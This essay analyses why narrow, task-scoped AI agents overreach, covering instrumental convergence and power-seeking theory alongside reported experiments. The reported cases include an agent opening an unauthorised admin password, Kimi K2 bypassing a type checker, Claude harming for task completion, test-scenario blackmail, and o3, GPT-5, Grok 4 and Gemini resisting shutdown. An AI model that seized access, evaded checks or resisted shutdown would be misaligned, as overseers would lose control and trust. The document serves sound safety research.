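# Instrumental and non-instrumental reasons for misbehaviour in narrow, task-scoped AI systems

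## What counts as a reason for an AI system to overstep its task

An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, so that it can carry out work as well as answer questions. Whoever assigns the work usually also specifies when it ends and which actions the agent may take. A task-scoped system is an AI system working within such limits, however general its abilities are. Sometimes such a system takes access, resources or influence that its assignment did not grant. This is a form of overreach, which means any action the assignment did not authorise, whatever the cause. The cause is usually harder to establish than the overreach itself.

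Take an invented but ordinary case. A company asks a coding agent to repair one failing test in its billing software and gives it a login for a practice database. The practice database refuses the connection. The agent searches the disk, finds a file with an administrator's password for the live customer database, and opens it. Nobody gave it that file. At least six explanations fit:

- The password helps with the assigned task. With it the agent can reach a database, run the test and finish.
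- The password helps with some other goal. Suppose training left the system aiming at high marks from whoever grades its work; an administrator can alter the records the grader will look at.
- The system seeks access for its own sake, as a collector seeks stamps.
- Opening such files is a habit, or part of a character. Training may have rewarded reading every configuration file in sight, or the model may have slipped into the role of a resourceful hacker. Neither requires any plan for this password.
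- The agent made a scope error, meaning a mistake about what it may do or about which systems belong to the task. It took the file for part of the project.
- It was chance. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge, and this one wandered into the wrong directory.

Several of these can hold at once. An agent might open the file because the password helps and also believe, wrongly, that it may.

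The right fix for misbehaviour depends on its cause. *Why did my model do that*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), describes a hypothetical coding agent that has put a bug into the code that monitors it. That looks like scheming, but confusion or a mistake could produce the same bug. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, from the same forum, considers a model that deletes oversight code. A simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape oversight will find a way round it. The post also lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. These were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is benign. The post also uses "benign" rather broadly, since one of the ten is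 a model that put finishing the user's task ahead of the risks of its methods.

### Goals, reasons and motives

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a further goal. An agent that wants the billing test to pass has an instrumental reason to open the administrator's file, even if it never notices the file. A motive is a goal that explains an action because the system acted to achieve it. An agent can have a strong instrumental reason to open the file and still open it out of habit, in which case the reason doesn't explain the action. The claim that a system did something because it was useful therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that it would have been useful.

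Usefulness also depends on the alternatives. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on a mirror of the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a traveller who could pay $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco but could also get there with a $400 ticket from somebody else. The billing agent could likewise have asked the user for a working login. If asking is easy and reliable, the goal of passing the test gives the agent little reason to prefer the file.

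*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that an experimenter can test. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made the other action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would no longer want to set the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would want to set it just as much if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

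In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative open to it, U its utility and Y a set of outcomes. Leaving aside a clause about random circumstances, the agent intends Y when

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held at the values it takes under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. That last condition keeps side effects out. Steps on the way to a goal do count, so an agent can intend to get the password without valuing passwords for their own sake. The expectations are the agent's own, which matters for scope errors: a system that takes the live database for a practice copy does not, in this sense, intend to enter a live database.

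An observer of animals can start from basic drives such as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that no such list exists for language models, and that researchers dispute what drives they have, if any. One modest approach is to count as a motive any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. This definition requires no claims about feelings, and a single incident is hardly enough to show that a model has a motive in this sense.

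### Instrumental convergence

The best-known argument for expecting overreach starts from goals that have nothing to do with power. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot cannot play chess if it is switched off, so it will rate that future very low and act to prevent it. It also has a reason to gather space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, including chess, and nothing in the goal of playing chess gives it a reason to avoid hurting people in the process.

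Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and stated it more carefully. The thesis is that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, cognitive improvement, better technology and resources. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) restates the thesis. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent aim for people in modern societies, but people don't have a drive to do it.

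The thesis thus requires no separate appetite for power. GreaterWrong compares this to air travel, where nearly all passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, without any independent urge to buy tickets. The entry also presents the thesis as a default that holds for most goals but allows exceptions. This leaves open how far the tendency reaches in a given system. Narrow instrumental reasoning means seeking something because it helps with the current task in the current situation. A general instrumental drive would be a lasting tendency to seek power, resources or survival across tasks, where power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Commenters on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a study of models that resist shutdown, disagree about how much the difference matters.

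### Three senses of "narrow"

Omohundro's robot has a narrow goal but broad abilities, since it can break into other computers. People use "narrow" for at least three kinds of limit.

An ordinary chess engine can only produce moves, and no move can affect its power switch. It also has no concept of itself or of computing power. A program will not treat computing power as useful unless it somehow represents itself as a program that does better with more of it, or unless training happens to reinforce acquiring computing power without that understanding.

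An agent with a narrow assignment can still have broad abilities. The billing agent has one test to repair, but the model behind it could also draft a contract or map a computer network. Narrow permissions further limit what the agent may touch while it works, but a rule can forbid access that no technical barrier prevents. The company's rule, for example, limited the agent to the practice database, even though the agent could read everything on the disk.

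Most agents now in use have narrow assignments and permissions but broad abilities. Developers build them by giving a general model instructions, tools and a list of permissions for the job, which removes nothing the model has learned. Customers would not want those abilities removed, because the agent needs them for its work. To repair a failing test, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, guess why a connection failed and try another way in, and it can use the same skills to find a password file.

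### Four tests

*Model Incrimination*, a paper on whether bad behaviour reflects bad intent, begins its investigations by generating hypotheses. The six explanations above can serve as those hypotheses. They predict different behaviour when an investigator changes the situation, and four changes distinguish them reasonably well.

The first test is to remove the benefit to the task. An evaluator repairs the practice database, makes sure the agent knows that it works, and checks whether the agent still opens the administrator's file. If it leaves the file alone, the benefit was at least part of the reason, though not necessarily all of it. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity for three reasons together and would keep her money if only one of them held. If the agent opens the file anyway, usefulness to this task does not explain the behaviour, and the remaining explanations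 are hard to tell apart. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put a coin directly in front of it. The agent went on to the end of the level, which showed that it had not been after the coin. Ward and colleagues think it had a different goal, reaching the end, though a habit of running right would have looked the same.

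The benefit of overstepping can also shrink gradually. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* reports an experiment in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a code library. A type checker, a program that looks for a certain class of bug, blocked the commit because of many old errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as one would expect if it was avoiding the work.

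Changing only one thing is difficult, however. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did, but it refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, their definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. It more likely refused the second request because the added sentence made it look dangerous.

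A different intervention is to state the permission clearly. The company could write that the agent may use only the practice login and must stop and report if the login fails. If the agent then leaves the file alone, it may have misread its scope the first time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro seemed to have made that mistake in an investigation by a researcher named Singh. It had been ordered to use one specified tool and disobeyed when the tool was corrupt, but it stopped disobeying once the instructions covered a broken tool. However, a clear rule also gives the agent a stronger reason not to open the file, so an agent that knew all along that nobody had offered it the file, and opened it because it was useful, might stop as well. The result is easier to interpret if the agent disobeys the clear rule. An agent that restates the rule in its own words and then opens the file knew the rule, though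 it may still have acted from habit or from another goal.

This test needs more than one phrasing. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models obeyed an instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt (the standing text a developer puts before the conversation) than when it was in the user's message.

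A system may also overstep its task because it misjudges its situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has often treated test environments as puzzles that call for an unconventional solution, or as simulations without consequences. To check for such a mistake, an investigator can tell the billing agent that the database holds real customers' records and that nobody is running an exercise. If the overreach stops, a false belief probably contributed to it. If it continues, the agent may simply not have believed the correction, since a test might include the same statement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined security incidents involving Claude and found that the model tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. When an agent discounts evidence just when that evidence would oblige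 it to stop, its pursuit of the task may have caused the error.

Finally, repeat the run many times, unchanged. If the agent opens the file in 190 runs out of 200, chance is a poor explanation. If it does so once, chance is a good one, although a weak or rarely triggered motive would give the same count. A high rate does not say whether a habit or a goal is behind it. Low rates are treacherous too, as Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, demonstrate. They split the rate of harmful action into two factors:

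rate of harmful action = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A 5% rate of harmful behaviour could come from a model that always reaches a decision and nearly always refuses, or from one that reaches a decision in a tenth of its runs and chooses harm in half of those. In one study of simulated office environments, the low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision. The study tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so this finding may not hold for other models, but a low rate is ambiguous in this way for any model. Anthropic also urges caution about rates from its own audits, because it was looking for interesting failures, often with details tailored to particular models, and because a model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently in it.

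To repeat an incident, an investigator also needs the full message history and a copy of the file system from the moment it happened. Even these may not be enough if the agent interacted with live services outside the company. For many real incidents, the investigator therefore has only one run and whatever the agent wrote during it.

The chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts, is the best source of hypotheses about why it acted. When Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results in one test, nobody would have guessed from its behaviour alone that it had taken the material in front of it for a prompt injection, a hostile instruction planted in its input. The text is much weaker as proof of a motive, because a sentence can accompany an action without causing it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* cites work by Macar and colleagues, who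 found that sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed people in a test scenario. A model may also hold a belief at one point in its text and lack it at another, and factors that never appear in the text may influence what it does. If the billing agent wrote "the admin password should get this test running" before it opened the file, that would be a good reason to rerun the task with the practice database repaired, though the agent might still open the file.

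## The coffee-fetching robot: whether a bounded task gives reasons to seek power

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the argument for instrumental convergence with a household robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Being switched off would stop the robot from doing what it was asked, so it has an instrumental reason to keep people away from the switch, even if it has no wish to live. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls self-preservation perhaps the most obvious candidate for a convergent goal.

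Omohundro's chess robot had the same reason to stay switched on, but it could keep playing chess indefinitely, whereas the coffee robot's task ends when the cup reaches the table. Whether such a small task gives the robot much reason to acquire resources or resist people depends on quantities that Russell's line omits.

### What the extra access is worth

Suppose the robot could take something nobody gave it, such as the key to the cabinet that houses its off switch. Let p₀ be its chance of delivering the coffee without the key and p₁ its chance with the key. Let V be the value of the delivery to the robot, and C the cost of taking the key. The key is worth taking when

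(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

Here p₀ is the chance of success by the best permitted route, which may include asking someone for help. The cost covers whatever the robot would rather avoid: lost time, the risk that somebody notices and cancels the errand, and disobedience, if the robot cares about obeying.

Suppose p₀ = 0.99, p₁ = 0.995, and the coffee is worth 100 points. The key is then worth half a point, so getting it isn't worthwhile if doing so loses the robot more than that. Because no probability exceeds 1, even complete control of the house, the street and the power station would add at most one point. A robot told to bring as many cups of coffee as possible has no such limit, because more resources mean more cups.

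If taking the key has no downside for the robot, any gain in its chance of success is reason enough to take it, whether half a percentage point or a thousandth of one. Making the coffee less valuable doesn't change this, because the robot has nothing to weigh the coffee against. But taking things usually carries some risk, even for a robot that cares only about coffee. Suppose that with probability r somebody catches it at the cabinet and switches it off. Its chance of success with the key is then (1 − r) × 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 without the key only if r is below about 0.005. A one per cent chance of discovery would keep this robot away from the key. Designers can also add penalties deliberately, or cap the goal itself, as a later section describes.

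This argument assumes that the robot would almost certainly have succeeded anyway. A bounded task limits the gain to (1 − p₀) × V, which is a large part of V whenever the permitted route is likely to fail. If the owner switches the robot off on every second trip, p₀ is about 0.5 and disabling the switch is worth nearly half of V. For the billing agent from the previous section, the practice database has refused the connection. If nobody answers the agent's request for a working login, p₀ is close to 0 and the administrator's password is worth almost all of V. If usefulness to the task explains overreach, overreach should be most common where the permitted route has failed, however small the task.

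In the inequality, "helping" means raising the probability of success, which is one of several accounts of what it is to promote a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of promotion to work. The inequality also describes only a reason, which need not be the agent's motive.

### The power-seeking theorems

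Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can't fill in V, so Turner, Smith and colleagues asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) what most goals would favour. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it between states and each state carries a reward. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, only the long-run average reward matters. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more.

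A graph with three outcomes shows the main idea. A robot starts at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches outcome A, stays there and collects A's reward from then on. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, and at the next step it chooses between outcomes B and C, where it also stays. The three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If the robot doesn't discount future rewards, it heads for the outcome with the highest reward. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of the three are to the right. Going right is therefore optimal for two thirds of reward functions, even though the robot gets no reward for reaching the junction or for having a choice.

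Discounting changes the count. Let the rewards be uniform between 0 and 1. The robot now goes right only if γ times the better of B and C exceeds A. The better of two such draws averages 2/3, and because A is uniform, the share of reward functions that favour going right is

γ × 2/3

With γ = 1/2 this is one third, so most reward functions favour the branch with fewer options. The two branches break even at γ = 3/4. At γ = 1/2, even a thousand outcomes behind the junction would leave the right branch with less than half, since its share would be 1/2 × 1000/1001. An agent that discounts the future heavily has reason to take an immediate outcome, and speed usually matters when fetching coffee.

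Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average, over reward functions, of what an optimal agent could go on to earn from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the value of the best policy starting from s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it, and the factor in front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, outcome A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Neither number depends on the discount rate. So going right is still the power-seeking action at γ = 1/2, even though it is the worse choice under two thirds of reward functions.

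The paper includes a similar warning that doesn't depend on a heavy discount. In an example from its appendix, one action leads to a state from which three outcomes are reachable, and another leads to a state from which only two of those three are reachable. The first state has more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but going there is optimal for only a third of reward functions, those that rank the extra outcome highest. For the others, it is a longer route to the best outcome.

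In the general theorems, "most" refers to the ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for any reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. Suppose the right branch contains a copy of the left branch. Swapping the rewards of matching states turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right, and no two functions produce the same result. At least as many reassignments therefore favour right as favour left, and if the copy matches step for step, this holds at every discount rate. In the three-outcome graph, the junction adds a step on one side only, so the match fails, which is why discounting could reverse the result.

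A second theorem doesn't need such a match, because it concerns average reward, which depends only on where an agent ends up. Shutdown is one place it can end up, but most environments contain many others, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but arbitrary rewards replace the score, running straight into a ghost is a mistake for most sets of rewards. The same reasoning implies that a robot will tend not to stand for ever on any given spot in a room, since there are many other spots. Shutdown differs in that the robot can't pass through it on the way to somewhere else.

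These results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. The paper acknowledges that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. It only conjectures that agents which care about the distant future will accumulate resources at others' expense.

### Why the count matters little once the task is known

To apply the graph to the coffee robot, let A be the outcome in which it delivers the cup and then lets its owner switch it off, and let B and C be two ways of staying switched on in the house without delivering anything. The robot's reward is 1 for A and 0 for the others. The 1 could be assigned to A, B or C, and the theorem is correct that two of these three assignments favour going right, towards B and C. But this robot's reward function assigns the 1 to A, so it goes left and delivers the coffee.

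The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them. He writes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime.

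The count also depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. If the graph separately lists coffee with milk, coffee with sugar and black coffee, three of its five outcomes lie to the left, so the majority is now on that side. Thorstad's larger example, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a big network of harmless states where an agent can only count sheep in various ways and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If this is true, the danger has an easy remedy. If instead a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

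A defender of the theorems can reasonably answer that the states outside Dreamland should have separate entries and the sheep should not, because some differences between outcomes matter to many goals and others to almost none. But this answer assumes something about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need few such assumptions.

The count is easier to defend as a first guess for someone who doesn't trust that training produced the intended goal. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements are likelier in practice than others, but they reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward power-seeking of a bad kind. The CoinRun agent of the previous section, which ran past its coin, shows that distrust of training is sometimes justified.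 But the goals that training might plausibly leave in a coffee robot are few and unrepresentative of the possible goals: coffee on the table, cups moved from one place to another, a pleased owner. These goals have to be considered one at a time, because a robot that wants its owner to be pleased every day for years has a much better reason to stay on than one that wants this cup delivered.

### Useful to have, costly to pursue

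Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates the claim that an agent would find power, technology and resources useful from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom's thesis combines the two. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. The left-hand side of the inequality measures only how valuable the access is to an agent that already has it, and C can be greater than that value.

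He also has a counterpart to Russell's robot, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no need to improve its own mind, develop advanced technology or hoard resources, and doing any of these would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

To test the thesis more generally, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. How much the agent would like each way the world might turn out is given by a number, drawn independently and symmetrically around the same average. For any two options in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With more options or more stages, it becomes biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires (at least in many simple cases), and towards choices that allow more choices later. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*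 (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the second of these biases on different grounds, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The lean towards later choices, of which the three-outcome graph is a small example, resembles a lean towards power but can favour very different behaviour. Gallow illustrates the difference with a game of Russian roulette. At each stage the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires that can commit itself to a plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. In a comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow added that two of the biases have opposite effects on plans to gain power: such plans are more numerous, which favours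 them, but less predictable, which counts against them. He had no idea which effect would be stronger.

One common reply is that a very capable system could acquire resources with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes it is small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer to claims about an unknown superintelligence, but it is less effective against a claim about a coding agent on a company's computer. Opening a file takes a fraction of a second, and an evaluator can test how reluctant the agent is to open it. When taking access has almost no downside for the agent, it makes little practical difference whether the access is merely useful to have or also rational to pursue.

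In the milk example, too, the agent avoids hoarding resources because hoarding is slow. If forcing the shop's back door is quicker than queueing, the same goal favours burglary, unless the agent cares about something besides milk. A narrow goal and a tight deadline rule out slow ways of gaining power but not quick ones, and most of the ways a task-scoped system can overreach are quick.

Gallow also allows his random agent to have desires about its own actions. An agent calculating the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation, whatever it would gain by doing so. Allowing such desires makes convergence harder to establish, and it is a fair assumption for an agent about which nothing is known. But developers who reward finished work may produce systems that care more about results than about the steps toward them. How far this happens depends on training and can't be determined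 from decision theory.

### When one option gives more power than another

Russell's line compares being on with being off. Most choices involve giving up one kind of power to gain another, and Tarsney asks when we can say which is greater. He measures an agent's power in a situation by the set of lotteries it could bring about from there, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. He then considers a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but whose utility function is almost entirely unknown to an observer. The observer treats no outcome as special and rules out no pattern of preferences except indifference to everything.

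Tarsney examines four ways in which one situation, X, could give more power than another, Y:

| Relation | X gives more power than Y when | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | X extends the range of Y's lotteries in every direction | is practically certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after a relabelling of the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X |
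| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after a relabelling of the outcomes | is more likely to choose X |

On this account, Russell's robot was right to prefer staying on. A robot that is off can bring about only one lottery, the one that follows if it does nothing. With some idealisation, a robot that is on could get the same lottery by standing still, and it also has other options, so staying on ranks higher by inclusion. Gallow had objected that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but have consequences, since an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful situation will accept some small risk to reach it.

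He also proves that no ranking of this sort can cover every pair of situations. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have one of two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If three of the outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and the fourth is worth 0, the first kind of power gives it an expected value of 1, because it can rule out the bad outcome, and the second gives it 5/6. If only one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the first kind gives it 1/3 and the second 1/2. So we can't tell which power is greater, or which the agent will choose, without knowing something about its goals.

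Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. It is at least as good as any other situation for every agent of this kind, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that it will tempt most such agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides. The coffee robot fits the first condition closely. It already has a 0.99 chance of success, and, as the inequality showed, absolute power would raise that chance by only one percentage point. The strongest argument for convergence therefore has the least force for an agent that is already likely to succeed at a modest task.

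The gap in the ranking may matter less for small acts of overreach than for large ones. Tarsney thinks that real choices rarely satisfy the inclusion relation exactly, because nearly every action closes off something. But permissions on a computer are often nested. An agent that takes an administrator's password can do everything it could do before and much more, and about all it has lost is the chance to finish without having taken the password. The ranking is then fairly clear, but it doesn't settle what the agent will do. An agent that can already finish a known task gains nothing from the extra lotteries and is indifferent to them, so a habit from training can easily determine what it does.

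An agent can also gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any suggestion, which gives each of them absolute power over the toppings. Similarly, a billing agent that asks for a working login and receives one has gained power without overreaching.

### Other things the agent values

Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent's goals and what the agent will pursue is very close to Gallow's, but he emphasises a different reason for the gap. Money would help with many of his goals, but even a free and perfectly safe bank robbery would not tempt him, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. These scruples belong in the C term of the inequality.

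He then points out that even if many agents pursue some power, the argument for catastrophe requires them to pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and very few seek to rule the world. In his view, the theorems about shutdown don't show that agents would seek that much power. It may be true that an agent set on disempowering humanity would resist shutdown, but that doesn't explain why an agent would be set on disempowering humanity.

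Russell's book gives an example of an apparently benevolent task that leads to such an outcome. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours to run trials on them. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best available, and asked whether it would infect people to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models understand more of what a person means than the crude systems in such stories, which receive a goal only as a formula.

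Thorstad makes a similar point about goals that go wrong in training. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys for their own sake. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Something instrumentally useful had become a final goal. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge would make the same mistake, and notes that any current language model can explain why valuing the keys for their own sake is a mistake.

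Both replies are weakest where they move from what a model understands to what it does. What GPT-4o writes in a conversation about a hypothetical cure is poor evidence of what a model will do with a command line and a failing test. Claude models can explain why harm is wrong, yet Anthropic's review of its security incidents found Claude willing to do harm for the sake of a task. A model's scruples have to affect what it does, and training that rewards completed tasks may give them little influence.

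Thorstad's argument is also about catastrophe and mostly doesn't address smaller trespasses. He admits that he sometimes bends his own scruples, and accessing a password file is closer to that than to robbing a bank. His argument gives good reason to expect C to be very large when finishing a task would ruin humanity. For a file that nobody seems to be guarding, C might be almost anything, and it probably differs from model to model. An investigator can estimate it by varying how much the extra access helps and noting when the agent stops taking it. Kimi K2 Thinking, which bypassed the type checker less often when there were fewer errors to fix, behaved as if it had a threshold of this kind.

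## A shutdown warning during a maths task

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, built an experiment in which language models face nearly the same choice as Russell's coffee robot. Working at a command line, a model has to request and solve a few easy maths problems one at a time, then submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it receives a notice that its next request will shut down the machine. Palisade counts how often models interfere with the shutdown mechanism so they can finish, rather than make the request anyway and lose the chance to submit their answers.

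In the previous section's inequality, p₀ is close to 0 here, because a model that allows the shutdown never submits its answers. Interfering raises the chance of success to nearly 1, so it is worth almost the full value of the task, even though the task is only a handful of sums. Only C, which stands for whatever counts against interfering, can keep the model from doing it. An instruction to allow the shutdown adds to C for a model that cares about obeying. The model also learns from the instruction what the user wants, and much of the dispute over this experiment is about which of these two effects matters more.

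### Stricter and stricter instructions

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published the full version of the experiment in 2026 as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. It includes enough trials to rule out that the high rates were due to chance, though the thirteen models differed widely.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) interfered in 88% to 95% of runs when given no instruction about shutdown. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because Palisade had given the models a task and no reason to believe that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

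Palisade then added instructions of varying strength to the user's message. A plain instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate of shutdown interference to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task left Grok 4's rate at 67%. When Palisade added that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction", Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

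The instruction worked less well in the system prompt. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can interrupt AI agents, points out that the system prompt is supposed to rank above anything the user types, so this result is odd. Palisade could not explain the effect when it first saw it.

The highest rate of interference with shutdown that Palisade found despite an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97% (95% confidence interval, 96% to 98%). This is higher than any rate Thorstad reports, including those without the instruction. The model was probably Grok 4, with the instruction in the system prompt. If so, Grok 4 interfered slightly more often when the developer had forbidden it than when it had no instruction about it.

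Thorstad notes that most of the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from one of the thirteen models, and he thinks the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance. That is a fair reading of the runs in which Palisade gave instructions, but it is less convincing for the runs without them, in which models from two companies interfered nearly every time.

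### What Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, rebuilt the experiment to look for the cause of the behaviour. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports the results, mostly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice. A run counted as a failure if the model first looked around or tried to submit its answers early, even if it later allowed the shutdown.

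By this standard, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team warned Gemini in the first message that a shutdown notice might come and that it must comply, compliance rose to 84%.

In the runs where Gemini still did not comply, it wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to find a way to complete its task, or at least to avoid losing its progress. This is consistent with narrow instrumental reasoning. But Gemini also often wrote that the notice might be a trick or part of the real challenge. A language model classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample. It found remarks suggesting a trick or challenge in 33% of the failures without the advance warning and 89% of those with it.

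These percentages refer to groups of very different sizes. Without the warning, Gemini failed in 93% of runs. It wondered whether the notice was a puzzle in about 31% of all runs, and failed without wondering in about 62%. With the warning, these shares fell to about 14% and 2%. A plain instruction therefore prevented nearly all the failures in which Gemini took the notice at face value, but only about half of those in which it suspected a puzzle.

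A model that mistakes the notice for a puzzle has made a scope error, because it is wrong about what its assignment includes. One commenter under the post found this hard to excuse, and compared it to a student hiding their pen during a maths quiz after the teacher had told them to let anyone take it. A member of the team replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If you reached for the key to the next door and a voice announced that taking it would end the game early, you might well assume that the announcement was part of the game.

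The escape-room explanation fits what Gemini wrote, but it is less certain that it explains why Gemini acted. The sums were so easy that the notice might have looked like the real challenge, yet Palisade found that harder problems made almost no difference to how often models resisted. Gemini also mentions finishing the task in the same passages of reasoning. Believing that the notice is only a puzzle would help a model intent on finishing, because it removes the objection to carrying on. An evaluator could separate these two explanations by telling the model explicitly that the notice is not part of any puzzle and leaving the rest of the instructions unchanged. This is the third test in the opening section, and DeepMind reports no such run in its post.

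### Explicit priority, and a shutdown after the task

The team did run versions of the other tests. To make the permission clear, it rewrote the first message to say that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and to explain how to comply. In some runs Gemini had stopped issuing commands, apparently because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown, so the team added an instruction to keep requesting the next problem. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which the team had not used in drafting the message, never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 samples.

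The researchers next told the models that after the shutdown, somebody would wipe them and replace them with a newer model. If the models had a strong drive to survive, it should have appeared here, but compliance stayed at 100%.

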